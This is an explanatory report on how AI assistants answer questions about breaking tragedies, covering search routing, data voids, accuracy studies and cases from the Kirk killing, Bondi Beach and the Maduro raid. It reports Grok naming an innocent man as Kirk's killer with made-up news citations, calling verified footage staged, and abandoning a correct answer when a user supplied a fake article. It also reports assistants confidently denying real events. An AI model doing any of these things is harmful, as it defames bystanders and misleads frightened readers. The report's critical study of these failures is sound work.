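# How AI assistants should respond to tragedies still unfolding in the news

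## Why is an unfolding tragedy hard for an AI assistant to answer about?

AI assistants are general-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot and Grok, that answer questions in ordinary language. Many of them can search the web. When a shooting, bombing, earthquake or political killing is in the news, some people ask an assistant about it within hours. The event is still unfolding at that point, meaning that police, hospitals and reporters are still working out what happened, who was hurt, who did it and why. Questions about it are hard to answer because the public facts are few and keep changing, and because the assistant's training stopped before the event began.

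Suppose that at 6:10 one evening somebody opens fire in the main railway station of the invented city of Ostrand. An hour later a resident asks an AI assistant who shot those people, how many are dead, and why the anarchists did it. The assistant searches the web and replies that police have confirmed a shooting and closed the station but have announced no suspect or motive, and that a local broadcaster, citing a hospital, reports two deaths. It adds that it found nothing connecting anarchists to the attack.

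That is about all the public can know at ten past seven. The count of two deaths comes from one hospital, and a second may not have reported yet. A few detectives may know the gunman's name, and perhaps only the gunman knows the motive. The resident most likely got the idea that anarchists did it from a post seen on a phone, and asks the question as if their guilt were established.

### How the facts arrive

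Information about an attack usually emerges in a rough order, though the stages overlap. Within minutes, people at the scene share posts and videos. These are good evidence that something happened and where, but poor evidence of how many attackers there were, because gunshots echo and a crowd running from one entrance can look like a crowd fleeing a second gunman. Police tend to keep their first statement short, confirming that there has been an incident, telling people to stay away and saying that more information will follow.

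Then the casualty counts start to change. In the first hours they mostly rise, as rescuers reach more victims and some of the injured die. Police, hospitals and ministries may publish different figures because they count different people. Counts can also fall. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, New York's tally of dead and missing at the World Trade Center passed 6,000 within two weeks. The final toll there was under 2,800, after officials removed duplicate and mistaken reports.

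A suspect's name often circulates before officials give one, and it may be wrong. On the day of the Sandy Hook school shooting in 2012, major news organisations named the gunman's brother, who had nothing to do with it. Evidence of motive comes from diaries, messages, interviews and criminal charges, and it takes days or months to emerge, if it emerges at all. An FBI panel that studied the 2017 Las Vegas shooting found no single clear motive. Early accounts often need correcting, whether they come from witnesses or officials. After the 2022 school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, state officials first said that a school police officer had confronted the gunman outside the building, then said two days after the attack that nobody had.

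The place, rough time and kind of event tend to be known early. The final toll and the names of the dead come later, and police usually withhold the names until they have told the families. The attacker's identity, the motive and any failure by the authorities can take longer still to establish. Natural disasters differ a little, in that the cause of an earthquake is clear at once but the toll may take weeks. This order makes questions hard to answer, because people ask about blame straight away and blame depends almost entirely on the late facts.

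### From question to answer

An assistant's language model learns from text that ends at a certain date, called its knowledge cutoff. An unfolding event always falls after that date. A model answering from training alone has read about similar events but not this one, yet it can still sound informed. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six commercial chatbots, all older than today's models, on multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC reports in February 2026. Without web search, the chatbots chose the right answer from five options 51% to 61% of the time, compared with 20% for blind guessing. Guesses that accurate are hard for users to tell from knowledge. With search, the chatbots were right 89% to 97% of the time.

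An automatic process called search routing decides whether an assistant searches the web to answer a question. Searching uses computing power and keeps the user waiting, so platforms do not do it for every question, and the companies do not disclose how their systems decide. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University examined one case in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web* (2026). Hours after US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, ChatGPT told the technology magazine *Wired* that the capture had not happened. *Wired* attributed the error to the model's knowledge cutoff, which was September 2024 for that version. But when the Tow Center asked the same question two days after the raid, ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so it is more likely that ChatGPT did not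 search the first time.

One repeat of one question cannot show how often this happens, but it does show that the cutoff alone does not explain the error. *Wired* regarded such answers as expected behaviour, which leaves users to work out for themselves when an assistant is out of date. The Tow Center called them a product defect, since the companies advertise live search. The Tow Center has the better argument, because somebody asking about an attack an hour old cannot know how the router will classify the question. The error can also make people doubt true news they have already heard. Perplexity, another assistant in the *Wired* test, suggested that reports of the capture probably came from misinformation.

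If a search does run, the system turns the question into search terms, retrieves web pages and gives their text to the model to answer from. In the first hour there may be little to find. A search for Ostrand station might bring up timetables, an encyclopedia entry and a stabbing there four years ago. Suzgun and colleagues classified 1,497 wrong answers and attributed 38.8% of them to retrieval that failed to find sufficient information. Those errors clustered around very local details and specific names, and early reports of an attack consist mostly of these.

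A data void is a topic on which little reliable material exists yet. Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft coined the term, and he and the researcher danah boyd counted breaking news among the main kinds. One of their examples was Sutherland Springs, a small Texas town that hardly anyone had searched for until a gunman attacked a church there in 2017. For a while search engines had almost nothing to show about the shooting, and people who wanted to blame it on left-wing activists hurried to fill the gap. Such a void usually closes within hours, once newsrooms publish. Until then, ranking pages by relevance does not help much, because the most relevant page may be one that spreads the rumour.

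Even when a search returns good pages, the system has to choose among them. In 32.7% of the errors that Suzgun and colleagues examined, the chatbot found a page on the right subject whose details differed from those in the report behind the question, then answered faithfully from that page. During an unfolding event, an hour-old article can cause the same kind of error. Its count of two deaths may have been accurate when the reporter wrote it, but police may since have said five.

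Assistants also differ in which outlets they cite. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet never did. The researchers think this probably reflects the BBC's restrictions on automated copying, and which companies comply with them, as much as search quality. The outlet with the most careful account of an attack may be one that an assistant does not use.

In the last step, the model combines several texts of different ages and reliability into one paragraph. It can drop a qualifier such as "police believe" or attach a wounded man's name to the gunman. Such errors were rare in the BBC test, where facts attached to the wrong person, place or organisation made up 4.5% of the total and lost qualifiers 1.5%. But the test probably understates how much can go wrong at this step, because its questions came from finished articles and each had a right answer among its five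 options. An hour after an attack, the right answer is often that nobody knows, and the model needs the qualifiers to convey that.

### Where people meet these answers

The harm a mistake does depends on where it appears. In a private chat, one person reads the answer and can ask for more. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter from the Oxford centre's annual survey of news audiences, reports that, among people who use chatbots for news, 42% ask follow-up questions, 35% get the latest news, and 33% ask how reliable a news source is. Those habits suit an unfolding event fairly well, since a person who has seen a frightening clip can ask whether it is real. But no one else sees the answer, so no one corrects it, and it stays in the conversation unchanged after police have revised their account.

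An AI summary above search results reaches people who only meant to search. It is a few sentences long, which leaves little room to express doubt or name sources. Lieb (2025), in *Google users are less likely to click on links*, found that people who saw such a summary were less likely to visit other websites, so for some readers the summary is the only answer they read.

Google limits the danger by turning off its summaries for some news searches, particularly those about breaking or developing stories, and showing a row of news articles instead. When the Reuters Institute compared searches about the Iran war on Google's UK site, it found that Google showed no summaries for searches squarely about the latest news, but it did for more contextual ones. If that pattern holds, a search for "Ostrand shooting" would bring up headlines, while one for "Ostrand station security" might well bring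 up a summary.

A reply bot answers in public on a social network, as Grok does on X when a user tags it under a post. The person who tags it is often in the middle of an argument and wants it to say who is right. If the bot names the wrong man, everyone in the thread can see it, and some readers share screenshots that won't show any later correction. Grok can also draw on posts from X, where much of the rumour spreads in the first hour.

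In the Reuters Institute survey, 10% of people worldwide used chatbots for news each week in 2026, up from 7% a year earlier. The share was 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest. Only 1% of people called AI their main source of news. Press Gazette pointed out that use had not risen in the UK or the US.

US figures from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, seem to conflict with those from the other survey. According to RIA Novosti's *Опрос* (2026), a Russian state agency's report on the Pew data, 15% of American adults now get news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9% in 2025. Only 3% do so regularly, and 65% never do. Both surveys may be right, because the other one measured weekly use and Pew measured use "at least sometimes". Occasional use could be spreading in the US while weekly use stays flat.

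When news breaks, only 1% of US adults turn first to a chatbot, the Pew Research Center (2026) found. Mediaite's *New Poll Suggests Americans Are Shunning AI as a Breaking News Source* noted that this share was smaller than the poll's margin of error. People's preferred news organisation is still the most common first stop, at 36%, down from 54% in 2018. Over the same period, the share going first to a search engine rose from 15% to 28%, and the share going first to social media rose from 9% to 19%.

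Search is the more common way to encounter AI answers. The Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries* reports that 60% of US adults said they ever read the summaries at the top of search results. Simon's *AI is becoming an information gateway* (2026) reports that 57% of people surveyed in several countries had seen or used an AI-generated search answer in the past week. Neither figure is specific to breaking news, where Google's restriction should make the number lower.

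The Pew ranking and the habit of asking follow-up questions suggest that someone who asks a chatbot about an attack has typically already heard a version of it elsewhere and wants that version explained or checked. The resident of Ostrand, who already had the anarchists in mind, is probably not unusual. Such a person is also likely to believe the reply. In the survey that Simon describes, 72% of those who used AI for news trusted its answers, although only 21% of people gave more reliable information as a reason for using AI at all, compared with 64% who cited speed and ease.

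Three norms apply to the assistant's answer. Restraint means claiming only what the evidence supports so far, and leaving out any name, number or motive that doesn't have good evidence yet. Sourcing means telling the reader who vouches for each important claim and how old the information is. Tone means choosing words that suit a reader who may be grieving, frightened or angry, and may know someone who was at the station.

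## What did assistants get wrong in recent tragedies?

Journalists and fact-checkers documented serious mistakes by AI assistants after three events: the killing of the American activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, the mass shooting at Bondi Beach in Sydney that December, and the US raid that captured Nicolás Maduro in January 2026. They picked out answers that were wrong and did not count the correct ones other people got in the same hours, so the cases show how assistants fail but can't be used to estimate how often. Systematic tests had more mixed results. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) found that chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods put to them, while Full Fact (2026) got misinformation from several models.

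Most of the errors in the first two cases were Grok's, partly because its replies on X are public. A wrong answer in a private chat reaches the press only if a reporter receives it or the user passes it on. All the models involved are older than today's.

### Charlie Kirk, September 2025

A gunman shot and killed Kirk at a university event in Utah on Wednesday, September 10, and escaped. Officials did not name a suspect until Friday morning, when Utah's governor announced that 22-year-old Tyler Robinson was in custody. So for about a day and a half, an assistant could have said confidently that Kirk was dead but had no sound basis for saying who killed him. Grok made false claims about both his death and the killer's identity.

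The day after Kirk was killed, Grok said he was alive in a dozen replies found by CBS News. Other replies gave a false date for the shooting, called the FBI's reward offer a hoax, or described reports of the death as conflicting. When users posted authentic video of the shooting, Grok called it a "meme edit" with effects added for comedy, according to The Star's *False AI 'fact-checks' stir online chaos after Kirk assassination*. Perplexity's bot on X told a user on September 11 that Kirk was still alive. In another post, since deleted, it called the shooting a "hypothetical scenario" and suggested that a White House statement about the death was fabricated.

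Grok made a more harmful error about the killer's identity. While the gunman was still free, a post on X claimed that Fox News had named the killer as Michael Mallinson, a member of the Utah Democratic Party. The post drew more than 992,000 views, according to the fact-checking site PolitiFact. When users asked Grok whether the claim was true, it replied that Mallinson was the alleged suspect, "based on verified reports from CNN, NYT, and Fox News". NewsGuard's *After Kirk Assassination, AI 'Fact Checks' Spread False Claims* (2025) notes that none of the three had reported this. Grok probably took the Fox News attribution from the rumour itself, and it may have made up the other two. Users were right to check the claim, but the citations to well-known news outlets gave them a reason to stop checking.

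Mallinson, a 77-year-old retired banker, was in Toronto when Charlie Kirk was shot. His daughter phoned to tell him that people were sharing his photo as the killer's, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Canadian man falsely named as Charlie Kirk's shooter on social media* (2025). He had never heard of Kirk, and called himself an old socialist in an interview for CHCH's *Toronto man fights fake news that he shot U.S. influencer Charlie Kirk*. Thousands of posts blamed him while some right-wing influencers were calling for retribution against the left.

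CBS News counted 10 Grok posts that named the wrong suspect. Grok eventually posted a correction, but by then the wrong person's name and face were already circulating on X. Grok did not start the rumour, and nobody can say how much its replies added to the harm.

Grok also produced "enhanced" versions of photos the FBI had released of the man it was looking for. An image model cannot recover detail the camera missed, so it adds plausible detail instead. A sheriff's office in Utah reposted one of these pictures, then warned that it seemed to be AI-enhanced, with distorted clothing and facial features. Another AI-enhanced picture showed a man who looked much older than Robinson. During a manhunt, such pictures can direct suspicion at a stranger and make the real suspect harder to recognise.

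Late on Thursday evening, Google's AI Overview, the summary above the search results, wrongly identified the last person to ask Kirk a question before he was shot as the FBI's person of interest. The claim appeared when someone searched for that person's name. Google restricts these summaries for breaking news, but the restriction may have missed this search because it contained only a private person's name. The false claim no longer appeared by Friday morning.

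X did not respond to CBS News. Perplexity said that it "never claims to be 100% accurate" and that its bot lacked improvements the company had made elsewhere. The company removed the bot from X. Google said that the vast majority of searches on the subject returned accurate responses, and that its systems might have misread web content or missed some context. Google's account may well be true, but nobody can check it without the company's data.

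### Bondi Beach, December 2025

At about 6:45 p.m. on Sunday, December 14, two gunmen opened fire on a Hanukkah celebration and killed 15 people. A widely shared video showed a bystander, Syrian-born shopkeeper Ahmed al Ahmed, wrestling a gun from one of the gunmen. Al Ahmed was shot and wounded.

About three hours after the attack began, somebody posted on X an article that gave the credit to "Edward Crabtree", an IT professional who did not exist. Startup Daily's *How AI played a central role in spreading misinformation* (2025) traced the story through the night. The fake article came from a site with a name close to that of a real Australian outlet. The site's domain was registered that same day, and it carried only one other article. EBU Spotlight's *The Bondi Beach terror attack*, from the European Broadcasting Union, added that the author's photo changed whenever the page reloaded.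 The fake article's errors included having Crabtree leave home for his walk on a Saturday and quoting a former police commissioner as if she still held the post.

A Sydney reporter would have caught those slips quickly, but a search system that ranks pages by relevance may miss them because a detailed profile of the rescuer is exactly what the user asked for.

Nathan Ruser, an analyst at the Australian think tank ASPI, showed on X at 12:20 a.m. that the article was fake. Grok first named Crabtree five minutes later. Over the next hour or so, it repeated this to several users, then offered both names, then called the Crabtree story fake news from a newly created website. At 4 a.m. it was still sometimes naming Crabtree.

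Grok dropped a correct answer because of the fake article, which a hostile user had given it. Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, found that two users had taken offence at a viral post celebrating Ahmed's bravery as representative of Islam. One asked Grok for the hero's "real name", and it answered Ahmed. The other then pasted in the article, and Grok switched to Crabtree. This may be sycophancy, where a model agrees with the user at the expense of accuracy, or Grok may have treated the article as the newest source on the subject.

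Many of the people asking did not want information. One commented under a viral post that the hero was really Edward Crabtree, then tagged Grok and asked who Crabtree was, so that the answer would back up the claim. Startup Daily's writer thought that Grok's false replies did not spread widely and mostly reinforced what people already believed.

People got things wrong as well. *Fake hero, wrong suspect* (The Sydney Morning Herald, 2025) reports that Israel's prime minister at first told journalists that the rescuer was Jewish, and that CBS News picked up a false claim about an innocent man who shared a name with one of the suspects. A fair standard for an assistant in the first hours has to take these human errors into account.

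Grok's mistakes with pictures are harder to excuse. When asked about the video of Ahmed and the gunman, it replied that the clip seemed to show a man climbing a palm tree in a parking lot, "possibly to trim it". It added that the footage might be staged and that its authenticity was uncertain. Hedging usually makes a doubtful answer safer, but here it cast doubt on footage that news organisations had verified.

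*Grok spews misinformation about deadly Australia shooting* (AFP, 2025) reports that Grok labelled a real photo of Arsen Ostrovsky's bloodied face "staged" or "fake", and that users shared the reply. Ostrovsky is a lawyer, and a bullet had grazed his head. Conspiracy theorists called him a "crisis actor", meaning a person who pretends to be a victim. Somebody also used a Google image generator to make a picture of a make-up artist painting blood on him.

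Gizmodo's *AI Image Falsely Suggests Bondi Beach Terror Attack Was Staged* reported that Grok told users the fake image was real, and that ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot did the same when Gizmodo's reporter tested them. The lettering on a T-shirt was garbled, a make-up artist in the picture seemed to have an extra finger, and cars in the background merged into one another, yet ChatGPT cited the picture's "natural human anatomy". Gemini could do better because it can detect the invisible watermark that Google's generators put in their images. That method catches only pictures made with Google's tools, so a missing watermark doesn't show that a picture is real.

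Both errors supported the lie that the injury was faked. One reply made the real injury look false, and the others made the false picture look like a real photo of the injury being faked. Users on X posted ChatGPT's answer about the picture as proof. Ten days after the attack, *Article headline baselessly claims Bondi Beach attack conspiracy* (Wise, 2025) reported that a misinformation website had cited Grok to support its claim that the attack was a "false flag", meaning that somebody other than the apparent attackers was responsible. Grok had reportedly been asked the leading question "Does this image appear staged?", and its reply began with "Yes", which gave the website a quotation to use.

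Ostrovsky was in hospital with bullet fragments still in his head when he first saw the fakes, Wong reports in *'Millimetres from death'*. In June 2026 an Australian Royal Commission (2026) accepted as exhibits his post about the images, news reports on them and the hate messages he had received.

Grok's corrections mostly came after users pushed back. When journalists asked xAI, Grok's developer, what had gone wrong, they received an automatic reply reading "Legacy Media Lies".

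### The capture of Maduro, January 2026

On January 3, 2026, US forces attacked Caracas and seized President Maduro. Donald Trump announced the capture, and major news organisations had reported it by the time Brian Barrett, executive editor of *Wired*, asked four assistants about it. The answer was already public, unlike the identity of Kirk's killer.

In *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*, Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, writes that Claude and Google's assistant answered correctly about Maduro's capture, while ChatGPT and Perplexity did not. Barrett had asked him to explain the result. ChatGPT denied the capture and suggested that a person might believe in it because of sensational headlines, misinformation on social media, or confusion between sanctions and military action. Perplexity replied that Maduro remained president "as of late 2025".

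The split among the four assistants supports the Tow Center's view that search routing, not the knowledge cutoff, was at fault. All of their models finished training before the raid, yet two of the products gave the right answer. Perplexity's explanation also supports this view. Its spokesman told *Wired* that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so used less computing power on it, as CJR reported. That is a bad rule for breaking news, since a report that one country has seized another's president sounds like a fraud even when it is true.

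Marcus explained ChatGPT's later, correct answers differently. He found it answering correctly within a couple of hours and concluded that OpenAI had apparently patched this one problem by hand. If so, the correct answer the Tow Center got two days after the raid would show that the patch worked and reveal little about routing. But his only evidence was the changed answer, and a third test makes a complete patch unlikely.

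*How AI Has Skewed Narrative of Venezuelan President Nicolas Maduro's Capture*, published by the Indian news outlet Republic World on January 5, 2026, reports that ChatGPT used news articles to answer whether Trump had captured Maduro but treated them as speculative. When asked whether the capture was legal, ChatGPT said that Trump was not the sitting president and that the event was fictitious. Gemini, Grok and Perplexity all confirmed the capture.

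ChatGPT seems to have searched when answering the first question but not the later one. Republic World reported the model's cutoff as August 2025, seven months after Trump took office, so it should have been able to name the president even without searching. An older model may have answered the later question.

*Wired* and the Tow Center disagreed over whether such errors were expected behaviour or a product defect. Marcus blamed language models themselves, which he says lack a stable picture of the world that they can revise, so companies constantly have to work around the problem. He is right that a model on its own has no information about this morning's events. But Claude and Google's assistant also run on language models, and they coped, so the limitation does not excuse the two products that failed.

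Even if the failure to search was expected, it doesn't explain why ChatGPT and Perplexity denied the raid. A model whose training data ends in a certain month could say that it has no information about today. Instead, both assistants presented finding no sign of the raid as evidence that it had not happened. CJR granted that the date in Perplexity's reply made it technically accurate, but objected that the reply implied that somebody had misled the user.

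### Where the errors came from

Assistants denied real events in two of the three cases, but probably for different reasons. In January, the likely cause was that no search ran. Grok draws on posts from X, so its statements that Kirk was alive may have come from a search that returned false information. S. Shyam Sundar of Penn State University told CBS News that a model may pick up doubts about a death if enough people voice them. Forcing a search would fix the first problem but could make the second worse. Meta's assistant had also denied the July 2024 attempt on Trump's life.

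Wrong names came from two later steps, choosing sources and summarizing them. With Mallinson and Crabtree, the system accepted a bad source, and in Mallinson's case the model then added better sources to it. The Google summary may have started from good pages. Accurate reports of the Kirk shooting could mention both the last questioner and the FBI's person of interest, and a model can merge two people into one when it condenses several reports. Better sources would prevent the Crabtree error but might not prevent one like Google's, which requires checking that the summary still matches each name to the right role.

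False names still circulate after attacks. After a gunman killed three children and a teacher at a school in Bend, Oregon, on October 15, 2026, a post on X named a suspect, said police had confirmed his identity, and asked people to spread it. Police had said only that the suspect was a 16-year-old local boy, and *The Washington Post* named somebody else the next day. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) covers the post, not any assistant's answer. But an assistant that searched X that evening could have found a post claiming police confirmation, much as the Mallinson post claimed Fox as its source.

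Errors about pictures begin with verification, a step that ordinary news questions do not involve. A fact-checker finds out who filmed a clip, matches the buildings to a place and looks for earlier copies. Grok's replies seemed instead to describe what the picture resembled. Besides the palm tree error, AFP found that Grok had identified a photo of Ahmed as an Israeli hostage of Hamas, and footage of the attack as a cyclone that had hit Australia earlier that year. Grok corrected the cyclone answer after a user pressed it to look again. Researchers told AFP that AI can help professional fact-checkers locate images but cannot replace them.

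Grok also contradicted itself. After the governor named Robinson, one Grok post called him a registered Republican, while others said he was a nonpartisan voter. Voter records show no party affiliation. A reply bot probably generates each answer from scratch, using its search results and what the user has written. That would explain why Grok called the Crabtree story fake in one thread and repeated it in another hours later. A company that wants a correction to last has to store it where every later answer will use it.

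Assistants sometimes implied a motive through the labels they used. Grok described Mallinson as a registered Democrat before anyone had established why Kirk's killer shot him, and the label suggested a political motive. A Google summary also hinted at a motive by claiming that a Ukrainian database of perceived enemies had listed Kirk. NewsGuard searched the database and did not find him, but pro-Kremlin sources were already citing the summary. Google said that the summary violated its policies and that it was acting on the problem. The preliminary hearing for the man accused of killing Kirk did not begin until the summer of 2026. *Charlie Kirk's assassination, one year later* (Putterman, 2026) describes how the rumours of the first days had by then grown into more elaborate conspiracy theories.

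## How accurate are assistants on news only hours old?

In February 2026 Suzgun and colleagues tested six chatbots on the day's news, and four of them picked the right answer more than 90% of the time. Some other researchers found serious faults in nearly half of assistants' answers, and others found that chatbots repeated about a third of the falsehoods put to them. Much of the gap comes from differences in what the researchers asked and what they counted as an error. They also asked at different times after the event, and hardly ever within hours of an attack or disaster.

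### Plain questions about the day's news

On each of 14 days, Suzgun and colleagues took fresh reports from six regional services of BBC News: US and Canada, Arabic, Hindi, Russian, Turkish, and the French-language service for Africa. A language model turned the reports into 150 multiple-choice questions a day, 25 per service, and six chatbots with web search answered them. That came to 2,100 questions and 12,600 answers.

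Google's Gemini 3 Flash did best, with 95.6% correct. Grok 4 came second, followed by Gemini 3 Pro at 93.7% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet at just over 90%. GPT-5 answered 85% correctly, or about one error in every seven questions. GPT-4o mini, an older, smaller model included for comparison, scored 69%. These scores are high by past standards. On RealTimeQA, an earlier test built from weekly news quizzes, the best systems got about 60% in 2022 and just over 80% in 2024.

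Multiple choice makes the task easier, though. A chatbot that has found nothing useful can still rule out unlikely options, and the options show what kind of answer is expected. On April 6 the researchers asked the chatbots one day's questions both with and without the options. Accuracy fell from 86.9% with the options to about 70% without them. Gemini 3 Pro lost 11 points, Grok 4 lost 13 and GPT-4o mini lost 22, but the models' ranking stayed the same.

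One day is a small sample. Three language models graded the answers, and they agreed on almost 95% of them, but no human checked the grades. The lower figure is still the better guide to ordinary use, since people who ask about the shooting at Ostrand station don't supply five possible answers. Even that figure may overstate accuracy, because the questions gave the date and described the event precisely, while a worried person may type only "who shot those people". Accuracy also dropped sharply when the researchers planted a false detail in the question.

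Gemini 3 Flash, which came first, also wrote the questions. The researchers estimate that this raised its score by about one point at most, enough to affect the order at the top but not the overall findings. A bigger problem for unfolding events is that answers were marked correct if they agreed with the BBC's report. This is reasonable for settled facts, but two hours after a shooting the BBC's own casualty count may be wrong, and a chatbot could be marked right for repeating it and wrong for giving a newer count from the police. The researchers also didn't have people answer the same questions under the same conditions, so nobody knows whether a careful reader with a search engine would score higher or lower than 90%.

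### Where the wrong answers came from

The chatbots relied heavily on search. Without it, Grok 4's errors on the 25 US and Canada questions rose from 0.8 to 12.2 a day. Its accuracy fell by 46 points, the most of any model, while GPT-5's fell the least, by 31. With search on, 71.5% of the errors began with a failure to find the right material.

Suzgun and colleagues use the term source divergence for answers drawn faithfully from the wrong page. In one example, a BBC Hindi report put Indians at 7% of the world's merchant seafarers, while English-language maritime sources gave 10–12%. The chatbot gave the figure from an English source. That figure might be defensible for another definition or year, but it wasn't the answer to the question, and a user who followed the link would find a real page with that number on it.

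Assistants can mistake the scope of a question in any language. The researchers describe answers that gave a figure for crude oil imports when the question was about all imports. This kind of mistake is easy to make with disaster tolls, since different organizations count different people.

Some chatbots found the right evidence but overrode it with their own reasoning or prior assumptions. This accounted for 8.2% of all errors but 21.2% of Gemini 3 Pro's. After an attack, such a chatbot might find a report that police have not identified a motive, yet give the motive behind similar past attacks. Three language models sorted the errors into types, and all three agreed on only 54.5% of them, so the shares are approximate. Retrieval errors were far enough ahead of every other type that they would still be the most common even if many errors were missorted.

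A cited source is weak evidence that an answer is right. GPT-5 cited at least one source in 97.8% of its answers but ranked fifth in accuracy, while Gemini 3 Pro, which cited sources least often (in 84.7% of its answers), ranked third. About a third of US adults who get news from chatbots struggle to tell what is true from what is false, according to Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026).

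All six chatbots scored lowest in Hindi. They answered 79.3% of the Hindi questions correctly, compared with 89% to 91% for the other five services. They wrote fluent Hindi but often failed to find the Hindi report and used an English page instead. They cited English Wikipedia more than any other source for Hindi questions. Many of the failures concerned village-level incidents or remarks by people the English-language press had barely covered.

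Language accounts for only part of that gap. BBC Hindi runs more local, transport and education stories, which the chatbots handled badly everywhere, and the researchers sent their questions from servers in the US, which may have biased the searches towards English pages. But somebody asking in Hindi about a bus crash in their own district is asking the sort of question the chatbots got wrong, so the overall score would give them too much confidence.

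### What journalists found in whole answers

An answer can include the right number and still mislead if its link doesn't support it, it lacks context or it expresses false certainty. Multiple-choice scoring misses these problems. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a European Broadcasting Union (EBU) study run with the BBC, journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. In May and June 2025, they asked the assistants 30 questions that had come from audiences, in 14 languages, and read the answers in full.

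The journalists judged 2,709 answers and found at least one significant issue in 45% of them. That figure covers several kinds of fault, though people often quote it as an error rate. Sourcing problems were the most common. In 31% of answers, a link did not support the claim, nobody could trace the claim, or there was no source at all. The journalists found significant problems of accuracy in 20% of answers and missing context in 14%. Gemini accounts for much of the sourcing figure, with serious sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, against 15% to 24% for the other three assistants. All four had similar rates of significant accuracy problems, from 18% to 22%.

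Most of the questions were not about that day's news, but one of the worst results was for a question about a disaster. Asked how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake about two months earlier, the assistants gave answers with significant issues 47% of the time, not counting problems with sourcing. News about the earthquake had slowed by then, but articles with early tolls were still online, and an assistant could pick one of those or blend several. Journalists at Yle, the Finnish broadcaster, noticed that assistants often combined articles published at different times. In an extreme case, Copilot named Francis as the current pope and gave the date of his death in the same answer.

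So the trouble with an early casualty count doesn't end when officials publish a better one.

The journalists also complained about overconfidence. Assistants declined to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions. A BBC journalist wrote that Gemini had failed to give the simple and accurate answer "we don't know", and had offered an explanation instead. Two NASA astronauts had spent nine months on the space station after their spacecraft malfunctioned, but when asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini replied that they had not been, and suggested that the user might be thinking of a science-fiction film. Seven months later, ChatGPT made the same sort of error in its reply about Maduro's capture.

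Public broadcasters have a stake in how these products are judged, because the products use their journalism and may take their audience. The EBU has also been pressing regulators to act against the companies. The broadcasters told the assistants to use the broadcasters' own sources where possible, which few ordinary users would do. This instruction may have led assistants to credit a broadcaster with things it had not published, increasing the number of sourcing faults. It seems less likely to have caused the wrong death tolls.

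Among answers that the BBC judged, the share with a significant issue fell from 51% in a first round, with answers from December 2024, to 37% in the second. The two rounds used somewhat different methods and versions of the products, so the fall suggests improvement but does not reliably measure its size. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to repeat the research on a rolling basis, but it does not seem to have published another round. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), a report on an EBU event that July, still gave the 2025 figures.

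In a more recent test of whole answers, Forum AI, a startup led by a former head of news partnerships at Meta, put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. According to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, though only 36% contained a factual error. Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI model, and Anthropic asked to see the underlying data. Forum AI also found that the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were the most likely to contain buried errors.

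### Questions built around a falsehood

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tests how chatbots respond to claims that are circulating and known to be false. For each round, its analysts choose ten such claims and write three prompts about each, so every chatbot gets 30 prompts.

NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor* describes the three styles. If the false claim were that anarchists attacked Ostrand station, the "innocent user" might ask whether anarchists did it. The "leading prompt" would be a question that presumes their guilt, such as why they did it. The "malign actor" would ask for a news article about the anarchist attack, perhaps with an instruction to bypass the chatbot's safeguards. An answer that repeats the claim counts as misinformation, even if it includes a warning to be cautious.

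The style of prompt makes a large difference to accuracy. In April 2026, NewsGuard tested Le Chat, the chatbot of the French company Mistral, on false claims about the Iran war. Le Chat repeated the claims in 50% of its answers in English. It did so for one of ten neutral prompts, six of ten leading prompts and eight of ten malicious prompts.

Some critics therefore think the prompts are rigged to produce bad results. NewsGuard replies in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* that many people do use chatbots to confirm what they already believe, and that others use them to make propaganda. Some of the people who asked Grok about Edward Crabtree after the events at Bondi Beach, for example, plainly wanted him to be the hero. But the malicious prompts measure a different danger from the other two kinds. Someone who asks for a false article isn't misled by getting one, though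 the people who read it later may be. An average of all three kinds therefore doesn't show how likely an ordinary reader is to get a wrong answer.

NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) found that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 18% of their answers in August 2024 and in 35% a year later. Over the same period, the share of responses in which they declined to answer or said they had no information fell from 31% to zero. NewsGuard thinks the two changes are connected because chatbots that could search the web stopped avoiding news questions and began answering from whatever they found, including sites that propagandists had built for chatbots to draw on.

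The chatbots also refuted the false claim more often, in 65% of answers in 2025, up from 51% in 2024. NewsGuard's press release (2025) acknowledges this improvement, reporting that the combined rate of false answers and non-responses fell from 49% to 35%. In effect, a little under half of the lost non-responses became correct answers and the rest became false ones. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) noted that web access and a greater readiness to answer had made the chatbots more useful for some questions but more dangerous for others.

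The reported doubling of false answers is also doubtful. NewsGuard picks new claims for each round, and its results vary widely from month to month. The chatbots gave false answers 28% of the time in June 2025, 20% in July, according to NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), and 35% in August. A comparison that ended in July would have shown hardly any rise. Scores for individual chatbots are even less reliable, because each is based on 30 answers. In August 2025 they ranged from 10% for Claude (3 false answers) to 57% for Inflection's Pi (17 false answers), according to Euronews (2025). A gap that wide probably reflects a real difference, but a gap of two or three answers would not.

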